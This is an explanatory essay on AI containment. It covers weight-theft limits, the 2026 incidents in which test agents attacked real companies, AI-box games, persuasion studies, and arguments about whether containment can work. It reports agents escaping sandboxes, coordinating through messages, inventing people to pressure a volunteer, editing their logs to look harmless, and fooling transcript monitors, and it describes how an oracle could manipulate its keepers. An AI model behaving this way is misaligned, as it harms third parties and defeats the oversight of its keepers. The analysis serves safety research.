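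A slow theft gives defenders more time to notice. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) models this with a fixed chance of detection each day. If that chance is *p* and the theft takes *T* days, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. With a 1% chance of detection per day, a theft that takes 1,000 days has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of success.

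Compression greatly improves the thief's odds. Brown and colleagues report that a thief could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss, if the thief uses some compute to restore the model afterwards. They start from two-byte weights, so the factor for the one-byte weights in this example is 8 to 50. The lower end is better supported because it comes from a direct test of a restored model, though that model was small, with 1.5 billion weights. Smaller models also have smaller files before any compression.

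| What the thief takes | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 1 gigabyte per day | Chance of avoiding detection at 1% per day |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| One trillion weights | 1,000 GB | 2.2 hours | 1,000 days | Under 0.01% |
| The same, compressed 8 times | 125 GB | 17 minutes | 125 days | 28% |
| The same, compressed 50 times | 20 GB | Under 3 minutes | 20 days | 82% |
| 100 billion weights | 100 GB | 13 minutes | 100 days | 37% |
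| The same, compressed 8 times | 12.5 GB | Under 2 minutes | 12.5 days | 88% |

The last two columns are pessimistic in assuming that the thief can use the whole daily allowance, since answers to real users would normally take up most of it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking how likely the model is to have honestly produced each piece of its output, which limits how much stolen data the output could hide. The check doesn't help if the model gives away its weights as part of its intended behaviour.

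The bigger difficulty is that a data cap also limits legitimate traffic. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text service receives ten 500-word pages a day. That is about 30 kilobytes, so a cap of one gigabyte a day would serve roughly 33,000 people. Popular AI services have hundreds of millions of users, and images and video take far more data than text.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an early public case for upload limits, is more hopeful about a company's most powerful model. It argues that such a model will probably produce at most a few orders of magnitude more data in its lifetime than its weights contain, and perhaps much less. Its author, who stressed that he was not a security expert, guessed that there was about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and a 60% chance that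 they would at least be a useful line of defence.

Defenders can also use compression. Redwood suggests keeping a weaker model that nobody would mind losing both inside and outside the protected data centre. The data centre then has to send only the parts of the strong model's output that the weaker one would not have predicted. With a similar method, Rinberg and colleagues shrank chatbot text to about a tenth of its size, so the same cap on outgoing data could serve about ten times as many people.

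They also tested a much more extreme method, in which a small model drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it, and a large model sends back only the ten replies. On easier sets of problems, the small model then solved 23% to 72% of those that it had failed and a larger model had solved. On harder sets it solved 7% to 38%. These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because on the easier sets the small model did about as well when it answered its own questions, and the large model could see the correct solutions when it replied. Still, they give a rough idea of how useful a model could be under the yes-or-no restriction that Babcock and colleagues considered for heavy containment.

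When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the systems that hold its weights. Unusually heavy outbound traffic can alert its security systems, which can then block it. The company expected to lower the bandwidth limits until a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being caught, so those limits were presumably not that low yet. It also said that it had to learn what data was leaving its systems to set up the controls.

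A cap on data volume does little to prevent harmful actions or leaks of small secrets. One gigabyte a day is almost 12 kilobytes per second, so a page of text gets out in about a quarter of a second. A password, the outline of a new training method, or the commands for an attack on another company's computers would easily fit under the cap. Redwood adds that intruders who can't remove the weights could still run the model where it is, unmonitored and for their own purposes. The OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face didn't have to take their weights with them, and a limit designed to protect a terabyte file would probably not have stopped them.

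## What failed in AI test environments in 2026

Between July and September 2026, four AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents had attacked real organisations or people during tests of hacking ability. Much of the press called these cases escapes, but the tests covered in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) had an open internet connection throughout.

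The word "escape" covers several different failures. Sometimes a model breaks through working isolation. Sometimes the isolation was never in place because someone set up the environment incorrectly. Testers may also grant internet access on purpose, and the model then misuses it. In each case, the people in charge may not notice for weeks or months. A stronger sandbox helps in the first case, but not when the testers themselves left a connection open.

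| Case | Isolation | When it happened | When the developer or tester recognised it | When the public learned |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Models defeated it | Internet access from 26 May, intrusion 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (its source) |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | Never in place | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | Never in place | January | August | 9 September |
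| Google | Never in place | May | Late July | 18 September |
| Meta | Never in place | By late July | Late July | 5 August |
| AISI | Testers granted internet access | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |

In a typical test of this kind, the agent has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The testers switch off the filters that stop customers from using a released model for hacking, because they would hide what the model can do. The agents in these incidents therefore had instructions to attack something and fewer safeguards than a customer's agent would.

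These conditions make the incidents poor evidence of how often agents misbehave in everyday work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a later test of how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around it, and reports that adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could cut that tendency more than a hundredfold.

### Isolation that models defeated

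The models at OpenAI installed software through an internal service, which was the weak point because it had outside access. In Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argued that this link meant the environment was never truly sealed off. She has a point, but the models still had to find flaws that OpenAI didn't know about, so it is fair to say they defeated the isolation.

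The trouble began outside the hacking tests, so prompts that tell a model to hack things can't fully explain it. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run on 8 May could not finish a spreadsheet task because the files it needed were online. It tried to reach the internet through the internal service and failed. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded, and agents that were supposed to work separately were using the service to leave one another messages.

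On 4 July the agents' heavy use made the service fail, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. Its staff revoked the agents' access, added restrictions and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. A day later, agents were back on the internet by another route. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test, ran commands on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

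OpenAI recognised the wider activity only on 19 and 20 July, after an alert about its own network. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and publicly disclosed its models' role the next day. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

A day earlier, Booth reports, OpenAI had announced that it had shut down another internal deployment after a model got out of its sandbox. An unnamed employee told him that models had broken out before and that the company could not patch everything a creative AI might try.

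### Isolation that was never in place

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents, involving six runs, all in environments from Irregular, a company that builds and runs such tests for several AI developers. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, it had a live connection.

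In the first incident, the practice target shared its name with a real company. Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's web application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

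Anthropic had switched off its filters for these tests, as is usual, but the models still had their ordinary safety training.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this is not much use as an estimate of risk because the total covers runs in which internet access was merely possible. The search was also incomplete. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found a set it had missed that contained a fourth incident, from January.

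The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model accidentally broke its practice target, which made the task impossible. It tried to quit eight times, but the environment gave it no way to do so. It then looked for other ways to finish the task and attacked an outsider's machine.

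Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider follow-up search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This makes it less likely that many serious incidents at Anthropic remain undiscovered, though the result depends on one Claude model's judgment of what others did.

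Irregular's mistake affected other developers. Gold, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave Meta's Muse Spark model internet access. The model exploited a flaw in another company's systems. Eastern Eye's *After Anthropic and OpenAI, Meta says its AI hacked another company's system* reports that Irregular traced the incident to the same problem as Anthropic's cases and denied that it was a sandbox escape. It also describes a separate Irregular test in which an OpenAI model attacked a live website it mistook for part of the exercise.

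Google's case was the last to become public. In May, its Gemini model got into the systems of three companies, again during an Irregular test with an internet connection that should have been closed. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* quotes a statement from Irregular saying that this was the same issue already reported. Google said that the model had stopped all three times.

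These cases are closer to one failure than to several independent ones, because four developers relied on the same contractor and one mistake in its environments reached all of them. Other testers may have a different record. METR (2026) did an initial scan of its own tests and, by the end of August, had found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone outside them.

### Internet access that testers granted

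AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the conditions a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of hacking exercises with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

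By that count, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. The rate is only a rough guide, since most of the actions belonged to one connected effort. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that several cases had come close to causing it and that alert people had prevented it.

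AISI stated that no model had escaped. It had run the agents in virtual machines to protect its own systems, and no agent tried to break out. The sandbox worked as intended, but nothing comparable protected everyone else, because AISI had chosen to give the agents access to the whole internet. It had accepted that risk with earlier, weaker models, and it says it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

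### The dispute over cause

In its first account, on 30 July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. It argued that the models had been told something false about their environment and had arguably been reasonable to believe it. In ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests*, Jake Moore of the security company ESET also blamed people. He called the problem a design fault, because AI models reach the outside world only if humans give them the access or the tools. His explanation fits the Irregular cases but not OpenAI's, where the models got internet access that nobody had meant to give them.

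Anthropic's view then changed. By 31 August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security and two faults in the models. The assessment of 9 September named these faults as biased reasoning, which means reading the evidence selectively in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, which means continuing to pursue a task even when that could cause harm.

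The company at first took the models' written reasoning largely at face value, and later said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. For the September assessment, its researchers restarted the models from various points in the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when the researchers made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown individual pieces of the evidence without the history, were much more likely to judge that the systems were real.

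Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and hardly ever questioned that assumption. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

The experiments also weakened one of Anthropic's reasons for optimism. In July, the company had noted that only its newest model, the internal research model, stopped on its own when it realised the target was real. In most of the reruns, that model kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

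OpenAI and AISI both point to hard or impossible tasks as part of the cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some similar cheating earlier. At AISI, faulty instructions led some agents to believe that no legitimate solution existed. That can't explain everything, because agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed.

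The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic still believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. But models behave differently in the same situation. In a simulated replica of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know how worrying the 30% is.

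Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task in its four incidents. These findings are the main evidence against interpreting those incidents as an AI plotting against the people overseeing it, but they don't extend to the other incidents. OpenAI's agents worked together for days. In AISI's worst case, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after somebody publicly challenged it.

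### How long it took to notice

At OpenAI, 54 days passed between the first unintended internet access and the alert of 19 July, despite several earlier warnings. In late May, one team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test in which agents were misusing the internal service. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. The people who handled the incident of 5 July either did not know about the agents' messages or did not grasp their significance. A rule about who has to be told and who can stop a test would have helped more than better alarms.

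Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. It stopped it, announced it on 16 July, and went to the police before it knew where the attack had come from. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

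Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of its first three incidents and about seven months to find the one from January. The two victims it could reach in July had not noticed anything either. Google learned of its case from Irregular about two months after it happened. AISI was much faster. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the fourth day of the activity, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Such monitoring might have blocked the agent sooner.

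Outsiders depend on what the companies choose to disclose, so the list of known incidents is probably incomplete. Google told the public nothing until the *Wall Street Journal* asked. According to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), Google argued that disclosure was unnecessary because the model had done no damage and had disconnected on discovering the mistake. Observers replied that breaking into company networks was a serious containment failure whatever happened next. Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* mentions another case, in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. OpenAI did not disclose it until Reuters reported it.

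Independent investigators have seen only part of the record. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the OpenAI incident over six days on the company's premises. Their inquiry covered the period from 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the first month of internet access and the final days before OpenAI realized what was happening. Anthropic's broader agreement with METR provides an initial eight weeks and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

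Closer monitoring can also fail. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the old transcripts, the ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But another type, which reads transcripts afterwards for signs of sabotage and extreme recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model had argued at length that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true.

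## Whether a far more capable system could be contained at all

People who doubt that any container could hold a system far more capable than its keepers usually point to the monitors and people who read its output, rather than to flaws in the software. Either can miss an attack by taking the model's argument at face value. Other skeptics have tried to prove mathematically that containment is impossible, or argue that a box restrictive enough to be safe would be useless.

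### A box that only answers questions

The simplest way to use a contained system is to ask it questions. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined an "oracle AI", which acts in the world only by answering questions. A person decides what to do with each answer. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

People ask an oracle questions in order to act on its answers. This is dangerous because a system that can predict how they will react can choose an answer for its effect. Suppose engineers ask an oracle why a power station keeps failing. It could name a real fault whose repair requires connecting its own servers to the station's network. The answer would be true, and the engineers would make the connection themselves.

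The philosopher David Chalmers considered a much tighter box, a simulated world from which nothing can leak. People would watch the system inside without talking to it, and the laws of the simulation would allow no action that reaches the real world. He concluded that a truly leakproof world is impossible, or at least pointless, because watching it lets information out. A system that understood human psychology could behave in ways that made its observers want to release it. The observers would therefore have to keep information about people out of the simulation, including hints that somebody had designed it.

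Today's leading models already fail that condition because developers train them on trillions of words that people wrote. Chalmers still thought simulated worlds were worthwhile for early systems, because people would have some time to observe a system before it had any control over the real world.

Another idea is to seal the system off completely and read its work only after switching it off. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that the system could design its work to trick the readers into switching it back on outside the sandbox.

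### The box experiments

Many people reply that they would simply refuse to let the system out. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, tested this reply by playing the AI himself. The other player, the gatekeeper, chatted with him privately by text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could refuse to release him for any reason or none, and would receive $10 or $20 for doing so. Yudkowsky could not offer bribes or make threats outside the game, and he could not win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release.

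Yudkowsky won his first two AI-box games, then played three more for higher stakes, winning one and losing two. Justin Corwin ran 26 games with no time limit and won many, but not all, of them. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, found Yudkowsky's rules lacking and wrote a new version, which makes results even harder to compare.

The AI-box games suggest that someone who firmly resolves beforehand to keep an AI contained may still be talked into releasing it, even when a human plays the AI. They are weak evidence for anything more. Yudkowsky's five games are too few to estimate a success rate, and his opponents had sought out the argument. Both sides kept the conversations secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the winning arguments would work on a trained guard. A gatekeeper might have given in to draw attention to the risks of AI, for example, and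 every gatekeeper knew that nothing dangerous would get out.

The rules also let one gatekeeper alone decide on the release, whereas the Guillotine design would require five votes out of seven. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

### Measured persuasion

Researchers have since measured how well real AI systems persuade people. Some of the strongest evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The control was a chat about something unrelated to politics.

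Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, shifted opinion by 8.3 points. They had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the debaters returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, it still shifted opinion more than they did, but by a smaller margin.

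AI was also better than professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate. People who talked to an AI gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than the comparison group did. Professional fundraisers who had worked for that charity's own campaigns, or for the firm that ran them, raised donations by 7 pence.

In an August 2025 experiment with 12,988 participants, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also found that four chatbots shifted opinion roughly one and a half times as far as the human comparison did.

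The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human length and speed. Without those limits, its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. Keepers could therefore weaken this kind of persuasion by limiting how much text the AI can send, although a more capable system might need fewer words.

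People also find it hard to learn from experience that an adviser is bad. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with either an AI that always argued for the right answer or one that always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback after each question, people came to follow the accurate adviser 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without feedback, the inaccurate adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%.

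Even feedback did not fully protect people who were unsure of their own answer. In one experiment, an adviser that had been wrong on all four previous questions still persuaded 61% of them to switch on the fifth, when about 40% might have switched by chance. People noticed that the adviser was often wrong, but they could not tell whether it was making mistakes or had been instructed to mislead them, which a keeper would need to know.

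None of these experiments tested whether an AI could talk a trained keeper into breaking a rule. The participants were students or paid volunteers with no duty to resist, and Jones and colleagues found that people were harder to persuade when they were confident. The effects on political opinion also faded, from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but fading offers little protection if a single decision is enough to release the system. In AISI's tests, the volunteer pressured by an agent refused its code, so people can resist at least current systems.

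*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that earlier studies did not record how often models resort to manipulative tactics. A model that relies on facts when researchers ask it to persuade someone might behave differently if it had its own reasons to escape containment.

### A proof about predicting harm

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that there is a mathematical reason why a superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than the most gifted people, can't be contained, whatever the people reading its output do. The paper drew wide press coverage after a journal published it in 2021.

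The proof starts from the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine which will happen for every program and every input. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts, running forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if the prediction is "runs forever". The procedure would then be wrong about that program.

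The argument then goes from halting to harm:

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm(*R*, *D*), that always finishes and correctly reports whether program *R*, given input *D*, will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs *T* on *I* with no connection to the outside world and then, if *T* stops, does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm harms people exactly when *T* stops on *I*. If *T* runs forever, HaltHarm never gets to the harmful part.
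4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm therefore reveals whether *T* stops on *I*.
5. Since *T* and *I* could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm cannot exist.

To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it could run any program and that its input is as complex as the state of the world. They define containment as a strategy that stops the system when it would harm people and otherwise lets it act. Such a strategy would need Harm, so they conclude that containment is impossible too.

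The proof that Harm cannot exist is sound. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge accepts it but disputes what follows from it. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) explains that the theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but engineers need guarantees only about the particular program they are working with. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem.

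Alfonseca and colleagues used the example of "busy beavers", which has since come to illustrate the reply. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all programs of a given size on a very simple kind of computer. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. In 2016, about 40 programs of one small size were unresolved because nobody had proved that they would run forever. By 2024, an online collaboration had settled every program of that size with a computer-checked proof.

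CSER also argues that developers could build a highly capable AI that does not run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. Alfonseca and colleagues have a better case here, as they expect that a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change would be too general to verify formally. Today's agents already write and run many kinds of code, and nobody can prove much about what a network with a trillion weights will do. CSER concedes that an AI's behaviour may be unpredictable in practice.

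But a container doesn't have to predict harm. A disconnected cable blocks all messages, harmful or not. Moon and Varshney's proof about the layer around an agent holds whatever the agent tries to do. The impossibility proof depends on isolation, because step 2 assumes that *T* can do no harm while it is disconnected from the outside.

The theorem rules out a filter that always gives a verdict and never errs in either direction. A filter that blocks everything it cannot show within an hour to be harmless is still possible, but it would also block many harmless things, perhaps including most of what people wanted from the system. In the abstract of the published version, Alfonseca and colleagues say that "total containment" is impossible, which is easier to defend than their title.

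### Usefulness against safety

The objection that a safe box would be useless has three premises:

- A contained system is useful only if its output changes what people do.
- Output that changes what people do gives the system some influence over the world.
- A far more capable system can choose output whose effects its keepers can neither foresee nor check.

If all three are true, keepers can make a system more useful only by giving it more influence that they cannot check. It is hard to dispute that useful output changes what people do, or that this is a form of influence. Whether the keepers can check the output depends on what they ask the system.

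Suppose the keepers allow only yes or no answers, and they want to find the two prime numbers whose product is a given very large number. If the large number has 1,024 binary digits, the smaller prime has at most 512. The keepers use 512 questions to ask whether each digit of the smaller prime is a one, then divide the large number by the result to check the answers.

Finding the primes is extremely hard, but checking them takes a fraction of a second. There is only one right answer, so the system can't hide a message in its choice of answer. It can only give the right answer, give a wrong one or refuse. If the keepers release the replies on a fixed schedule, the system can't use their timing to send a message either. The keepers have learned something valuable and given the system almost no influence, so the third premise fails here.

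Suppose the keepers of a contained system list 1,000 possible drugs, ask it whether each one will work, and test only those that get a yes. If the system says yes to just one, it has chosen one option out of 1,000, which takes about 10 bits of information. A trial can show whether that drug works, but not whether the system rejected a better one or whether the drug has a side effect that nobody thought to look for. Testing a random sample of the rejected drugs would help, but it would add to the cost of the trials.

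If the keepers ask whether it is safe to build a more powerful system, the answer is a single bit, but they may be unable to check it until it is too late. That bit could matter far more than 512 bits about a prime number. The number of bits is therefore a poor measure of safety unless the keepers also control what they ask and test the answers.

Narrow answers have another benefit, because Jones and colleagues found that a conversation persuaded people much more than a bare statement of the answer did. Narrow answers can also be useful, as Rinberg and colleagues' experiment with ten yes-or-no replies showed. A contained system could therefore answer some useful questions quite safely. But people would most want a superintelligence for questions of strategy, policy and long-term research, where checks are slow or don't exist.

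### Using a dangerous system only a few times

Yampolskiy argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He co-wrote the 2017 containment guidelines but considers containment a temporary measure at best. He writes that "there is no such thing as partial safety" when a system could threaten human existence. His argument concerns the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

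Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, agrees that containment would eventually fail but thinks it could work for long enough to be useful. If each use of a system carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of getting through *n* uses safely is 0.9999^*n*, which is about 90% for 1,000 uses, 37% for 10,000, and less than 1 in 20,000 for 100,000. Turchin therefore wants people to save the most capable systems for a few important questions. They might ask such a system once to write a narrower program that searches for new drugs, and then use only that program.

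This calculation assumes that each use carries the same risk and doesn't affect the next. A system with its own plans might behave well 999 times and wait for the question that gives it the best opportunity. Nobody knows how to measure a risk of 1 in 10,000 for such a system, since testing would use up many of the permitted questions.

The proposal also doesn't suit a commercial product. More than 700 million people use ChatGPT each week, according to figures that Jones and colleagues cite. Even if each person sent only one message a week, the system would receive over 1,100 messages per second and exceed Turchin's limit of 1,000 uses in less than a second.

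Turchin also wants to keep the system below a threshold of capability. He compares this to a nuclear power station, which holds a chain reaction at a steady level and isn't built to contain a nuclear explosion. Most of his safeguards are meant to stop the system from improving itself and to detect when it turns against its keepers, before it learns to hide its intentions. He thinks people could use a system below the threshold many times without risking a global disaster, but that asking even one question of a system far enough above it would be too dangerous.

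He does not know where the threshold is. It may depend on a combination of factors, such as programming skill, knowledge of the world and access to money, so a system that looks weak on one measure could already be past it. His 50-plus safeguards could still help with a system of about human ability. He thinks they would probably not hold a superintelligence, but values them as a way to prevent one from arising.

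### A system whose goal is to shut down

Turchin's threshold would be easier to enforce if the system switched itself off on reaching it. Conitzer proposes giving an AI the main goal of shutting itself down, with helping people as a second goal if it can't. The AI would then help people while it was too weak to shut itself down, but would switch itself off if it turned out to be more capable than expected.

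The design places one sandbox inside another. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability is enough to escape it. A button that shuts the system down sits just outside it. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, so the button is much easier to reach than the outside world. To detect skill at manipulating people, for instance, the designers could set puzzles about what other people are thinking and open the inner sandbox when the system solves them. The puzzles would have to be easier than manipulating the system's keepers.

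Conitzer sketches a proof that developers would never create a dangerous system this way, provided that four things are true of every dangerous level of ability:

- Some lower level of ability is enough to get out of the inner sandbox.
- Developers test a system between these two levels before they try anything stronger.
- That system does get out and press the button immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

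The conclusion follows easily, because a system in the gap would shut itself down, ending development there. Conitzer presents the proof mainly to show how much it assumes. The designers would have to anticipate every dangerous ability, and progress could not skip over the gap. Training would also have to instil the intended goal, which developers can't yet do reliably. The design would fail if the system could manipulate people before it could open the inner sandbox.

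The assumption about developers may be the weakest. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests within days of its security incident in July 2026, and agents soon got back onto the internet. A company whose best model kept shutting itself down would feel similar pressure to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. Conitzer shares this worry and wants developers to study each shutdown before continuing. He offers the design as an addition to other safety methods, which could still work if this one failed.

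### Ruling by advice

A system can also gradually gain control even if its container works perfectly. Sotala describes a scenario in which people get used to doing what the system recommends.

Suppose a finance ministry keeps a model on isolated machines and lets it answer written questions from one committee. For several years it forecasts better than the ministry's economists. The committee stops asking the economists, who retire or find other work, and members who want to overrule the model have nothing to support their case. The model now effectively sets the budget, even though no data has left by a forbidden route.

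The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest why the committee might not notice if the model's advice got worse. People adjusted their trust when they learned the right answer soon afterward, but a budget's effects take years to appear and have many causes. The committee could protect itself by keeping some economists and regularly comparing their work with the model's. But when money is short, it is hard to justify paying for forecasts that the committee expects to be worse than the model's.

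Persuasion here need not involve deception. If the model's advice is better, each decision to follow it is reasonable, and no tripwire would detect a problem. Conitzer raises a related worry about his own design, that people might come to depend on a system that one day works out how to shut itself down. The same dependence on an ordinary system would make its keepers reluctant to switch it off.

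## The argument from many independent actors

Even flawless containment at one company does not contain any other company's models. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio similarly writes that even if people knew how to build a safe superintelligence, it is not clear how they would prevent others from building dangerous ones.

Applied to containment, the argument has five premises:

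1. Dangerous AI capability comes within reach of many actors.
2. Access controls cannot reach all of them.
3. Some of these actors will not contain their systems, or will release them on purpose.
4. A release is hard to undo.
5. One release can be enough to cause grave harm.

**Conclusion:** careful containment by the leading developers does not make the world safe.

Premises 1 and 2 depend on how quickly capability spreads and how well access controls work. Premises 4 and 5 depend on whether people could stop a released system or withstand it. Premise 3 is about what people want and how careful they are.

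### What the premises have to share

The conclusion follows only if all five premises are true of the same level of capability at the same time. Anyone with a good home computer can run a small open-weight model, which supports premise 1, but releasing one more copy of it would do little harm. A superintelligence might do enormous harm, which would support premise 5, but nobody has built one. The argument needs a level of capability that becomes widespread and is dangerous despite the defences people have by then.

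Multiplying the premises' probabilities together, as a skeptic might, would understate the chance that all five are true, because the premises aren't independent. The more people who have a dangerous capability, the harder it is for access controls to reach them all and the more likely it is that one of them is careless. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, multiplying gives only 33%, but even a 33% chance that the world is exposed to grave harm would be reason for concern.

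The conclusion is only that containment by leading developers is not enough. It could still be very useful, because until others catch up, the leaders' systems are the only ones of their kind that anyone could release. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, list confinement among the most promising proposals for the medium term.

### The chance of at least one release

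In a simple model, each of *n* actors has a chance *p* of a release in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none of them has one is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one release is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which rises with *n*. The table takes *p* to be 1% a year. Its last column gives the value of *p* that would keep the chance of at least one release at 1% a year.

| Actors | At least one release in a year | At least one in ten years | Risk per actor that keeps the yearly total at 1% |
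| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 5 | 4.9% | 39.5% | 1 in 500 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 99.3% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 | 99.3% | Over 99.9% | 1 in 50,000 |

If each actor has a 1% risk per year, five actors over ten years face the same total risk as 50 actors over one year, so even a small group can't count on staying safe for long.

With 500 actors, the leaders' efforts barely change the total risk. If five of the 500 reduced their risk to zero, the chance of at least one release in a year would fall from 99.34% to 99.31%.

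Nobody has measured *p*, and 1% is only an illustration. The test incidents of 2026 don't provide an estimate, because staff could still shut those tests down. The model also assumes that all actors are equally careful, that they fail independently, and that every release is equally bad. All three assumptions are certainly false.

### Unequal actors

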